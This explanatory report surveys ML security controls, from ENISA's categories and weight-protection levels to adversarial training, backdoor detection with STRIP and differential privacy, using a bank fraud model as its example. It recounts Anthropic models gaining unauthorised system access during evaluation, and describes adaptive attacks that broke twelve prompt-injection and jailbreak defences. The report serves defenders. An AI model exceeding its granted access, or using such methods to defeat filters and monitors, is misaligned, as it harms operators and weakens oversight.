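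Many of these organisations also lack an AI governance policy. ComplexDiscovery reports that in the 2026 edition, 35% had none and another 33% were still developing one. The combined figure rose from 63% in 2025 to 68%, but this is weak evidence of a worsening trend because a five-point difference between samples of this size could easily be chance. Where a governance policy exists, it may deal mainly with fairness or permitted uses and contain little about security.

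Both surveys rely on what organisations report about themselves. In both, many organisations say they lack rules for AI, but neither survey measures whether employees follow the rules that exist.

### What an audit can establish

Suppose an auditor finds that the bank's former employees have no active accounts, the register lists every version of the fraud model, and each release has a signed approval. These findings show that the bank followed its procedures, but the model could still miss a thief's split purchases.

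Sotiropoulos warns that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems even after an organisation has applied controls. ISO/IEC 27001 concentrates on controls, whereas newer laws such as the EU AI Act can depend more on outcomes. OWASP therefore concludes that an organisation needs further evidence that it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

Organisational controls can supply some of that evidence themselves. The bank could test its recovery plan with an unannounced exercise in which staff have to restore last month's model. If this takes six hours, the bank learns roughly how long a poisoned model might stay in service after someone discovers it, which it could not learn from a signed copy of the plan.

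The bank could also require a test against altered payments before every release. The rule makes staff more likely to run the test, but only the result shows how well the model detects those payments. If the rule sets the pass mark at 50%, the bank can comply and still release a model that misses half of them.

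## Classic technical controls

A bank might have a rule that only four engineers may copy its fraud model's weights, but the rule works only if everybody obeys it. If the bank also encrypts the weights and gives the key only to those four engineers, any other employee who copies the file won't be able to read it.

Classic technical controls work the same way whether or not the component they protect was learned from data. Encryption, for example, protects a payroll spreadsheet in the same way as a machine learning model. One way to test whether a control belongs in this group is to imagine a bank replacing its fraud-detection model with its old handwritten rules. The bank could keep its encryption, login system and vulnerability scanner as they are, but it could no longer use adversarial training because there would be no model to train.

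### ENISA's ten technical entries

ENISA's technical group is broader than this definition. Its ten entries are:

| ENISA's entry | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Exposure of the model | Considering how widely others use or share the same design, and checking any model from the internet before reusing it |
| Components | Checking libraries, other software and outside models for flaws, and preventing tampering |
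| Risk analysis | Weighing attackers' motives, the sensitivity of the data, the hosting and the model's design |
| Data | Checking the sources, integrity, format, content and labels of all data the model uses |
| Reliable sources (sub-control) | Judging whether the people who contributed outside data or models deserve trust |
| Suspicious samples (sub-control) | Removing samples that could make the model behave strangely |
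| Indicators | Watching the live model for signs such as sudden changes in behaviour |
| Test environments | Protecting test data as strictly as live data, unless the team has made it less sensitive |
| Third parties | Meeting security requirements wherever suppliers are involved |
| Project process | Putting ML projects through the usual security reviews, including tests before release |

Several of these controls are activities rather than mechanisms. A risk analysis produces a document, and a supplier's obligations are set out in a contract. It is debatable whether risk analysis and data cleaning belong in this group.

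In its annex of practical examples, ENISA suggests protecting components with an inventory of equipment and applications, a plan for replacing obsolete technology, and regular automatic scans of operating systems, databases and networks. These measures are useful, but none of them deals with the files that contain models. The annex also has no example for assessing a model's exposure.

The entry on indicators is easier to put into practice. Suppose the bank's model normally stops 0.4% of payments, and one night the figure falls to 0.1%. Staff who received an alert would know that something had changed, but not whether the cause was an attack, a faulty data feed or a public holiday. ENISA also recommends detecting changes to a system's baseline configuration, which would show whether somebody had raised the threshold for stopping a payment.

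Test environments are easy to neglect because customers never see them. If the bank copies two million real transactions to a poorly protected test server, a thief can steal them from there instead of attacking the well-protected live server.

### Measures without an entry of their own

ENISA mentions encryption and logs only in its organisational group, under data security and incident response. Digital signatures, isolation and rate limits have no entries of their own, although an engineer would probably use all three to implement the controls in the table.

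Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them before it can score a payment. An intruder who controls that server may be able to copy the decrypted weights from its memory. Confidential computing reduces this risk with hardware that keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the processor.

Isolation limits what a program can reach, as in Microsoft's repair of the FFmpeg flaw. It matters just as much for AI agents, which are models that take actions on a computer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and attributes them to a misconfigured evaluation environment. A team can test for such mistakes before each evaluation by trying to reach an outside address from within the environment.

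Rate limits slow down oracle attacks. Suppose a fraudster needs a million scores to build a good imitation of the bank's model. With a limit of 5,000 queries a day per account, the fraudster would need 200 days using one account but only two days using 100, so the bank also has to make accounts hard to obtain and look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

Logs let staff notice such a group and find out later what it learned, though they stop nothing by themselves. The bank should record who sent each query, when, and which version of the model answered, and keep the log where an intruder on the model's server cannot edit it.

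### Checking components and model files

ENISA counts software, programming libraries and third-party trained models as components. A complete inventory of libraries and regular scans for known flaws would have caught Microsoft's outdated copy of FFmpeg.

Model files need a further check because opening one can run a program. Many models come in Python's pickle format, which stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Some of these instructions can call functions, including functions that run commands on the computer. An attacker who writes the file can therefore choose commands that run as soon as somebody loads it, with that person's permissions.

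A data scientist at the bank who downloads a model just to try it out could give an attacker access to every transaction the data scientist can read. A rule against deploying unapproved models wouldn't prevent this, because the damage would occur before anyone proposed deploying it.

A safer format leaves out instructions to call functions. A Safetensors file, for example, has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies these numbers into memory. Recent versions of PyTorch, a popular ML library, by default restrict what a pickle file can call.

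Neither approach makes a whole download safe. Safetensors stores weights, but a model also needs code that determines how to combine them. Some publishers supply that code as ordinary Python files, which can contain malicious code. The program that loads the model may also have security flaws.

A digital signature lets the bank detect tampering. The publisher calculates a hash of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key. The bank uses the matching public key to check that the file is the one the publisher signed. If an attacker has replaced the file on a download site, the check fails. But it succeeds if the publisher signed a malicious file, or if the attacker stole the private key and signed the replacement with it. A signature therefore helps only if the bank has good reason to trust the publisher.

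Scanners check model files for dangerous instructions without running them. Many rely on lists of functions that attackers have used before, so they can miss functions that aren't listed yet. A scanner may also read an unusual or damaged file differently from the program that later loads it. A list of permitted functions is stricter than a list of banned ones, but it blocks some legitimate models.

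A team could open an untrusted pickle file on an isolated machine with no valuable data, save only the weights in a safer format, and then destroy the machine. This removes any program hidden in the file, but not a backdoor that the model learned in training, because the backdoor consists of ordinary-looking numbers among the weights. Finding a backdoor requires testing the model's behaviour, which is an ML-specific control.

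### Controlling the data

Hashes can protect the integrity of training data as well as model files. When the bank approves a week's transactions, it can hash the whole file and store the hash elsewhere. If somebody later changes one label out of ten million from "fraudulent" to "legitimate", the file's hash no longer matches the stored one, and the retraining program can exit before training starts. This works only if the person who changed the label cannot also replace the stored hash.

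Labels sometimes change for good reasons, for instance when a customer disputes a payment a month later. The bank should save each correction as a new version, with its own hash and a record of who made the change.

A hash shows only that the data has not changed since the bank calculated the hash. The fraud ring that makes genuine payments to its own merchant has already added them to the data by then. To find those payments, the bank has to examine the data's contents or its effect on the model.

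"Reject on negative impact", or RONI, measures the effect. ENISA's annex names the technique without explaining it. Researchers originally proposed it for spam filters. At the bank it could work as follows:

1. Train a model on data that the bank already trusts.
2. Count its correct answers on a validation set, a separate collection of payments with carefully checked labels.
3. Add one new batch of data and train again from the start.
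4. Count the correct answers on the same validation set, and reject the batch if the number has fallen too far.

In an example with invented numbers, the validation set has 2,000 payments, and the model trained on trusted data alone gets 1,880 of them right. The bank rejects any batch that lowers this number by more than 14, or 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

| Training data (invented figures) | Correct answers out of 2,000 | Accuracy | Decision |
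|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data only | 1,880 | 94.0% | – |
| With batch A, ordinary payments | 1,886 | 94.3% | Accept |
| With batch B, ordinary payments | 1,874 | 93.7% | Accept |
| With batch C, many false labels | 1,812 | 90.6% | Reject |
| With batch D, the fraud ring's payments | 1,882 | 94.1% | Accept |

The margin allows for the fact that even harmless data changes some answers. Suppose retraining on an ordinary batch changes 40 answers between right and wrong, and each change is equally likely to go either way. The number of correct answers would then stay within about 12 of its old value 95% of the time. Without a margin, the bank would reject batch B, whose drop in correct answers was due to chance.

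Batch D shows the method's main weakness. The fraud ring only wants the model to trust one merchant, so if the validation set contains no fraud at that merchant, accuracy barely changes. A variant called tRONI ("targeted" RONI) measures the effect on particular inputs instead, but the bank has to know which inputs an attacker cares about.

A patient attacker could also keep the damage from each batch below the margin. If each of six batches lowers performance by half a percentage point, all six pass, but the model loses three points in total. This happens if the bank adds every accepted batch to its trusted data and compares the next batch with that enlarged set. The bank can prevent it by also comparing each new model with a fixed earlier one.

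The bank could also wrongly reject the data it most needs. A batch with many examples of a new scam may make the model slightly worse at detecting the older scams in the validation set. ENISA also suggests having a person examine important data. That would be sensible for a rejected batch, since an analyst can often tell a new scam from a set of false labels.

RONI requires another round of training for every batch. This may take minutes for a fraud model, but one training run for a large language model can cost tens of millions of dollars. A developer could at most try the method on a much smaller model and hope that the result also holds for the large one.

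### Protecting the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), is a common starting point for protecting weights. It deals with frontier models, the most capable of their time, and cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who stole the weights of such a model could run it without restrictions or monitoring for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

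RAND identified 38 routes by which attackers could steal model weights and sorted them into nine categories. Only five are specific to AI, including compromising the ML supply chain and using a model's answers to imitate it. The other 33 would threaten almost any valuable secret. Seven involve physical access, from smuggled devices to an armed break-in, and five involve people, through means such as bribery or extortion. The rest include software flaws, stolen passwords and forgotten copies on less secure machines.

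Protecting weights is therefore mostly ordinary security work, though on a scale that few companies attempt. RAND defined five security levels according to which attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The table gives examples for the first four.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access logs; a second proof of identity at login |
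| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers; encryption keys in a dedicated system |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Approval by several people; interfaces that make copying hard; query limits |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |

SL5 means protection from top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. The newsletter post *Securing AI from exfiltration* mentions the SL5 Task Force, a group trying to turn this level into a standard that AI companies could adopt.

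RAND based the levels on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They largely agreed about weaker attackers but less about states, and most considered the AI-specific routes very uncertain. They also broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk, although SL2 offers no protection against them. RAND describes its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard.

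There is little public evidence about which level companies have reached. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4, but acknowledged that no company had said so publicly.

### Limits on outgoing data

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because frontier models are large, such limits make their weights slower to steal. The limits were among more than 100 security controls Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4. Most of the others it named were established practice, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights.

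Limiting a network's total outgoing traffic slows the theft of model weights and gives the company more time to notice the unusual traffic. If the weights take up two terabytes, an intruder could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second. With a limit of ten megabytes a second, the same copy takes more than two days, and at one megabyte a second it takes 23 days. Anthropic aims to set a limit so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being detected, even after breaking into much of the company's network.

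An intruder could get around such a limit by storing each weight less precisely, which might shrink the file to a quarter of its size but would make the model somewhat worse. The company also has to let some data out to answer its customers, and a patient intruder could try to hide the weights in that traffic.

The control also does very little to protect small models. If the bank's fraud model takes up 50 megabytes, an attacker could copy it out in five seconds at ten megabytes a second. The bank has to rely more on access rights, encryption and keeping few copies.

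By February 2026, Anthropic no longer called the limits preliminary, and its risk report listed them first among ten notable controls for protecting weights. Anthropic did not publish the actual rate, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for its models. Other controls on the list allow only approved software to run on employees' devices, make privileged users log in again every hour, and reject requests from unapproved networks even if the password or token is valid.

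According to the same report, the controls are meant to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, but not a state that can exploit previously unknown software flaws. They also don't cover "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 includes insider threats, so Anthropic's stated aim seems to fall somewhat short of that level.

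The next edition seems to have changed little. According to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the ten controls still included the limits on outgoing data, and nation states and sophisticated insiders were still out of scope. Anthropic also argued that the incentive to steal model weights is growing because companies are closing the easier ways to misuse or imitate a model through its normal interface.

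### Authorised users with harmful inputs

RAND's study excluded misuse of a model's legitimate interface, and classic technical controls do little about it. For example, a thief with a stolen card may split a purchase into smaller payments. The requests reach the bank's fraud model from a genuine shop that has logged in correctly over an encrypted connection, and the number of queries is well below the limit. The model's file has a valid signature, and the log records every detail. None of these controls changes the low scores that the model gives the payments.

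## Controls specific to machine learning

To stop those split purchases, the bank has to change what its fraud model has learned, or change the model's inputs and outputs. A measure is ML-specific if it would make no sense in a system that has learned nothing from data, such as the bank's old handwritten rules.

ENISA's third group is broader than this because it also includes awareness training. The table sorts its 16 entries by the part of the system they change or examine. ENISA does not group them this way.

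| Part of the system | ENISA's entries |
|---|---|
| Training data | Adding adversarial examples; enlarging the training set; avoiding bias; matching the training to real conditions |
| Model | More resilient designs; models to which attacks transfer less easily; explainable models; a check for poisoning before release |
| Inputs and outputs | Modifying inputs; detecting adversarial examples; returning less information |
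| Privacy of training data | Differential privacy; federated learning |
| Surrounding processes | Awareness training; regular review of security levels; publishing less about the model |

Enlarging the training set dilutes poisoned data. If attackers control 1,000 of 100,000 records, adding 900,000 clean ones reduces their share from 1% to 0.1%. ENISA notes that this works better against attacks that reduce a model's overall performance than against backdoors. It would also do little against the fraud ring that pays its own merchant, because nearly all the records about that merchant would still come from the ring.

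With an explainable model, an analyst might notice that the model treats this merchant as trustworthy for no good reason. But ENISA warns that making a model's decisions easier to understand can also make the model easier to attack.

An attacker who cannot study the bank's model may train a substitute on similar payments, find an alteration that fools the substitute, and try it on the real model. One explanation for why this works, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is that different models learn overlapping boundaries between classes. ENISA suggests choosing a type of model to which such attacks transfer less easily.

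Federated learning would let several banks train a shared model without pooling their transactions. Each bank trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the weights to a central server, which combines them. A thief who breaks into the server finds no transactions. However, a dishonest bank can poison the shared model by sending harmful changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe ways for the server to recognise and exclude such changes, but say that motivated attackers can get past them.

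### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers alter training examples so that they fool the model, and then train the model to give the correct answer anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method, and Madry and colleagues developed it into an optimisation problem with two opposing goals:

minimise over w: the average over all (x, y) of [ the maximum over d in S of L(w, x + d, y) ]

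Here w is the model's weights, x is an input and y is its correct label. S is the set of alterations an attacker could make, and d is one of them. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the most damaging alteration for the current weights, and the outer minimum is the search for weights that keep this damage small.

For a fraudulent purchase, a common choice of loss is −ln(score), which is close to 0 if the model gives a score near 1. With invented scores, one round of training at the bank might go as follows:

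1. Take a fraudulent purchase from the training data. The model gives it a score of 0.95, so the loss is 0.05.
2. Search the permitted alterations for the one with the highest loss. Splitting the purchase in two lowers the score to 0.60 (a loss of 0.51), and splitting it between three shops lowers it to 0.20 (a loss of 1.61).
3. Adjust the weights so that the three-way split gets a higher score.
4. Repeat with other purchases, searching afresh each time, because the new weights may have a different weak point.

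Repeatedly searching for new altered examples during training is a much stronger defence than adding a fixed batch of them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that training image models on ready-made or weak alterations quickly fails against an attacker who adapts. The repeated search has given meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of attack it includes.

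ENISA's entry is ambiguous on this point. Its title, "Add some adversarial examples to the training dataset", suggests a fixed batch, and ENISA assigns the control to the data preparation stages, not to training. However, a footnote equates the control with "robust adversarial training", the usual name for the stronger method. A team that follows only the title could implement the weaker method.

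Training with the stronger method takes roughly 11 times as long if each search takes ten steps and each step requires about as much computation as an ordinary weight update.

Vassilev and colleagues add that adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. This could happen at the bank, where three small purchases by a thief look much like three by the card's owner. A model that learns to stop the thief's purchases will also stop some of the owner's. If the bank handles 100,000 legitimate payments a day and the share it wrongly stops rises from 0.2% to 0.5%, it will stop another 300 legitimate payments a day.

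The choice of S, the set of changes the model is trained to withstand, matters as much as the training. Researchers working on images often consider only changes too small for a person to notice, but real attackers have no reason to stay within that limit. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face verification company, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or presented pictures of somebody else. Training a model against invisible pixel changes would not prepare it well to detect a mask.

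### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Vassilev and colleagues name three classes of defence against evasion that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. The last two can guarantee a model's answer within stated limits.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the model's most common answer. If one answer is common enough, no sufficiently small alteration can change the result. With two classes, the guarantee covers any alteration smaller than

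σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.64. With p = 0.6 it is only 0.13. Because a team can test only a finite number of copies, it has to use a cautious estimate of p.

The formula measures an alteration by the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs. This works for an image in which every pixel changes slightly, but not when a thief replaces one purchase with three, because the model then receives three separate inputs instead of one slightly different input.

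Formal verification is an attempt to prove, from a neural network's calculations, that no change to the input within set limits will change the network's answer. It needs no random sampling, but Vassilev and colleagues say that it requires a lot of computation, scales poorly to large networks and works with only some kinds of calculation.

Similar guarantees exist for poisoning. A team can divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part and take the majority vote. Suppose the bank has 51 such models, and 40 of them vote to stop a payment. A poisoned record affects only the model trained on its part of the data, so an attacker needs poisoned records in at least 15 parts to reverse the decision. The fraud ring has hundreds of payments, so it could reach that many parts. But if the bank puts all payments to the same merchant into the same part, the ring's one merchant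 can influence only one vote. With either split, each model learns from only about a fiftieth of the data and will probably be less accurate.

### How defensive distillation failed

In 2021, ENISA recommended defensive distillation as an example of a design that resists evasion. Carlini and Wagner had already broken the technique in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017).

In distillation, engineers train one neural network on labelled data, then train a second to reproduce the first network's probabilities instead of the original labels. During training, both networks divide their raw outputs by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 20, the raw outputs for two classes must differ by about 92 to give one class a probability of 99%. The engineers set the temperature back to 1 when they deploy the second network,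 and a difference of 92 then produces a probability so close to 1 that a computer typically rounds it to exactly 1.

This rounding stops many gradient attacks because it makes the gradient of the usual loss zero, so the attacker can no longer use it to find which change to the input would help. In the original tests, distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

Small changes that fooled the network still existed after distillation, but the earlier attacks could no longer find them. Carlini and Wagner calculated gradients from the network's raw outputs instead of the rounded probabilities, and their attacks succeeded 100% of the time, with or without distillation.

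Other defences that hid the gradient failed too. Vassilev and colleagues describe a later attack that got past several of them by using an approximate gradient where the real one was useless. ENISA's annex nevertheless gives "gradient masking" as its example of reducing the information a model reveals.

ENISA's general advice to choose a resilient design is still sound, but distillation was the wrong example to give, and teams implement the examples in guidance. ENISA did word the example cautiously, saying that distillation "may allow" networks to cope better with evasion.

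### What a success rate means

An attack success rate depends on the attack used, unlike the result of a scan for a known flaw. Measured success rates against defensive distillation were 0.5% and 100%, and both were correct because the attacks were different. A team's record of the assumed attacker therefore has to include what the attacker knew, how many attempts and how much computing power they had, and which alterations counted.

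The team should report the model's performance on ordinary inputs as well as altered ones. Suppose one version of a bank's fraud model classifies 96% of ordinary payments correctly and stops 60% of altered ones, while another version's figures are 93% and 75%. The bank has to decide how many customers it is willing to inconvenience to stop more fraud.

ENISA found in 2021 that defences were hard to compare, and they still are. Vassilev and colleagues complain that papers routinely rely on different assumptions and methods. They recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, but this takes time, and researchers have little incentive to succeed in breaking their own work. Other researchers have often done it instead. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 defences of various kinds.

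Those attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker designed each one with knowledge of the defence it had to beat. Nasr and colleagues point out that surviving even a strong test of this kind does not prove that a defence works.

### Detecting backdoors with STRIP

A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger. Suppose the bank uses a model to sort photographs of customers' documents into passports, driving licences, identity cards and rejected images. An attacker has poisoned the training data so that the model classifies any picture with a small yellow sticker as a passport.

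Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed to catch such pictures by checking whether the model's answer is suspiciously stable:

1. Make many copies of the incoming picture.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean picture.
3. Run the model on every blend and record the probability it gives each class.
4. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities, which measures how uncertain the model is, and take the average.
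5. Flag the original picture if the average is below a threshold chosen with the help of clean pictures.

Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each class and Σ is the sum over the classes. With four classes, it can be at most 2 bits. If a driving licence blended with another document gets the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.85 bits, as expected for a confusing picture. If the yellow sticker remains visible in the blend, the model might give "passport" 0.97 and the other classes 0.01 each. The entropy is then only 0.24 bits, which is below a threshold of 0.6, so the picture would be flagged.

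ENISA's only example of how to check a model for poisoning before release is STRIP, which Gao and colleagues designed to inspect inputs while a model is in use. Before release, the bank would normally have only clean pictures to test, and STRIP cannot flag a trigger that is in none of them. ENISA also warns that STRIP can be very slow. If the bank makes 100 blends of each picture, it has to run the model 100 extra times per customer.

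STRIP depends on the trigger surviving the blending and still controlling the answer. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) describes a backdoor that did not meet this condition. In a test on 20 pictures from one class, the entropies with and without the trigger were very similar, and STRIP flagged none of the pictures. This sample is too small to show how often STRIP fails, but it shows that an attacker can choose a kind of backdoor that STRIP misses. According to *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an attacker who plans for STRIP can also make the entropies of clean and triggered inputs nearly identical.

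The problem extends beyond STRIP. Vassilev and colleagues say that most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers, whereas newer triggers can change with the input. The bank's fraud model uses amounts, times and merchants, so good results on images would be weak evidence that a defence suits it.

### Differential privacy

An attacker may want to know whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. If a bank trained a model only on customers who had fallen for a certain scam, learning that someone was in the data would reveal that they were a victim. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn this way.

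Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The table shows how confident an attacker can become that a record was in the data after seeing the trained model, assuming δ is zero and the attacker initially thought it equally likely that the record was or wasn't there.

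| ε | e^ε | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |
| 19.61 | about 330 million | over 99.9999% |

According to Vassilev and colleagues, the US Census Bureau used the last value for its 2020 release. This value guarantees almost nothing, but the figures in the table are upper limits on what an attacker could achieve, so the actual leakage may be lower. Vassilev and colleagues explain that organisations often choose a large ε because the theoretical analysis assumes the worst case, and a value small enough to give a strong guarantee can make the results much less useful. They recommend also measuring the actual leakage. One method is to add conspicuous invented records to the training data and test whether an attacker can detect them in the model's output.

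The allowance δ has to be very small. If the bank has ten million customers and sets δ at one in a million, the definition permits a method that publishes each customer's record with probability one in a million, which would expose ten customers on average.

The most widely used training method of this kind is DP-SGD. It works in small steps:

1. Choose a random batch of records.
2. Calculate how each record on its own would change the weights.
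3. Shrink any change that exceeds a fixed limit, so that no single record has much influence.
4. Add up the changes, add random noise, and update the weights.

Differential privacy adds noise that hides the contribution of any one record, but the noise also hides rare patterns. This is a serious drawback in fraud detection, where a new scam may appear in only five payments among millions. ENISA warns that differential privacy can greatly reduce a model's performance, and advises teams to consider first how much protection the data needs.

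The bank must also decide what counts as one record. If it protects single payments, a customer with 200 payments gets a much weaker guarantee, because the limit for a group of k records is k × ε. With ε = 0.1, the limit for that customer is 20.

For the same reason, differential privacy is a poor defence against the fraud ring. Researchers have proposed it against poisoning because it limits how much one record can change the model. But for a ring with 300 payments, the effective ε is 30, which is practically no limit.

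Differential privacy protects the training data, not the model, so it offers no guarantee against someone who queries the model to build an imitation of it. Vassilev and colleagues also cite several failed attempts to use it to hide general facts about a dataset, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute.

### Returning less information

The bank could tell shops only whether it has approved or stopped a payment, and keep the score private. This costs almost nothing and doesn't require retraining the model.

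Suppose a thief tries three successively smaller amounts and sees scores of 0.91, 0.86 and 0.81. The thief can tell from the falling scores that smaller amounts help, and roughly how much further to go. Without the scores, the thief would see only that all three attempts were stopped.

A thief who sees only whether the bank approves or stops a payment can still find the limit. If the bank stops a payment of 800 euros and approves one of 100, the thief can try 450 and keep halving the range that contains the limit. Seven attempts narrow the range from 700 euros to less than six. A real model uses many details at once, so the search takes longer, but researchers have developed efficient methods for attackers who see only the final class. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion attacks without inside knowledge of a model typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Other attacks use only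 the predicted class to find out whether a record was in the training data.

ENISA acknowledges that minimal information is often enough for an attack, and that an attacker may make up for missing details with more queries. Limiting information is therefore most useful together with a limit on queries. If a card allows only five attempts a day, even the simple search for the right amount takes two days, and the repeated attempts may alert the bank.

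### Language-model defences under adaptive attack

The bank's assistant for summarising disputes might read a payment reference that contains a hidden command. Developers have used more careful instructions, further training and filters to try to stop language models from obeying such commands.

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences in 2025. Some were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

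The team chose the attack method it thought most likely to work against each defence. In some attacks, a second language model proposed prompts and received feedback on how well they worked. Others used gradients. More than 500 people also competed to break defences by hand. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
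| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions that emphasise the user's real task | Over 95% each |
| RPO | An automatically optimised instruction against harmful requests | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on known attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter | Over 90% each |
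| PIGuard | A separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test of whether the input changes the model's task | Every case tested |
| MELON | A second run with a different task, to see if the model takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

AgentDojo is a benchmark that measures whether prompt injections can hijack AI agents. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of its standard, fixed attacks, and the reported figure for MetaSecAlign was 2%. Once the attacks adapted to the defences, more than 95% succeeded against each of the three. A team choosing among these defences by their published scores would have learned almost nothing about how well they resist an attacker who adapts.

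The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different tasks and benchmarks for different defences. Their assumptions also favoured the attacker. The automated attack on the filters had access to each filter's verdict and its confidence score, which a careful operator would hide. The attackers had ample computing power, because the aim was to test whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

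Hiding the details would still not have been enough, because the human participants broke every defence they faced despite having limited information and feedback. On a subset of scenarios where human and automated attacks could be compared, the participants succeeded in 100% and the automated search in 69%. The 100% means that somebody in a large group succeeded each time, not that a typical participant would.

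These tests date from October 2025, so they don't cover later defences. But they give a buyer good reason to ask whether anyone has tried to break a new defence with an adaptive attack.

### What a beatable defence is worth

ML-specific controls can still be worth the money, because most attackers don't have a research team's skill, time or computing power. ENISA argues that a defence can "raise the bar" even if an adaptive attacker can get past it. Vassilev and colleagues say that testing can close off enough routes to make an attack harder than many attackers are willing or able to manage. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a broader defence.

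Failed attempts can also expose an attacker. Suppose each malicious payment reference has a 0.5% chance of fooling the bank's assistant unnoticed and a 30% chance of triggering a filter's alarm, and that the bank blocks an account at the first alarm. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.3), or about 1.6%. Without the alarm, the attacker could keep trying until an attempt succeeded.

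An attacker who can easily get more accounts is much more likely to succeed. With 100 accounts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises to about 81%. The calculation is also based on an attacker who has to practise on the bank's own system. If the bank uses a filter that anybody can download, the attacker can find a working command at home without setting off any alarms, and others can then copy it without repeating the work. A defence therefore hinders attackers most when each attack needs fresh work, and the bank can make this more likely by changing the filter often or keeping parts of it private.

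Detection is also useful after an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which traces a poisoned model's wrong decision back to the training records that caused it. If the bank discovers that its model trusts the fraud ring's merchant, this could help it identify and remove the ring's payments before the next retraining.

How much the bank can rely on an imperfect defence depends on what happens when that defence fails. If the assistant can only write summaries for staff, a successful injection produces a misleading summary, which an employee may notice. If it can also issue refunds, the same injection can cost the bank money within seconds. Vassilev and colleagues suggest giving separate models different permissions. The model that reads payment references would then be unable to issue refunds, regardless of how well it had performed in tests.

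## Controls that fit more than one category

ENISA classifies "Integrate ML specificities to existing security policies" as an organisational control, but it classifies a control whose name begins "Integrate ML specificities to awareness strategy" as ML-specific. Both add material about ML to something the organisation already has, either its written rules or its staff training. At the bank, the same security officer could do both in one week, by writing into the policy that retraining counts as a change and by teaching the people who label payments how a fraud ring might poison the data.

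### Two questions behind three groups

ENISA's three groups combine two distinctions. The first is between processes that people follow and mechanisms that keep working once installed. The second is between conventional controls and those that make sense only for a system that learns from data. These distinctions allow four combinations, but ENISA separates processes from mechanisms only among the conventional controls, so the ML-specific group contains both.

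The table sorts 13 of ENISA's controls by both questions. The letters show the category ENISA gave each control: O for organisational, T for technical and ML for specific to ML. ENISA has no such table, and some of the placements are debatable.

| | Conventional | ML-specific |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Inclusion in asset management (O); risk analysis (T); third parties' security requirements (T); security reviews of projects (T); publishing less about the model (ML) | ML-specific points in policies (O); awareness training (ML); regular review of security levels (ML) |
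| Mechanism | Scanning components for flaws (T); protecting test environments (T) | Removing suspicious training samples (T); adversarial training (ML); differential privacy (ML) |

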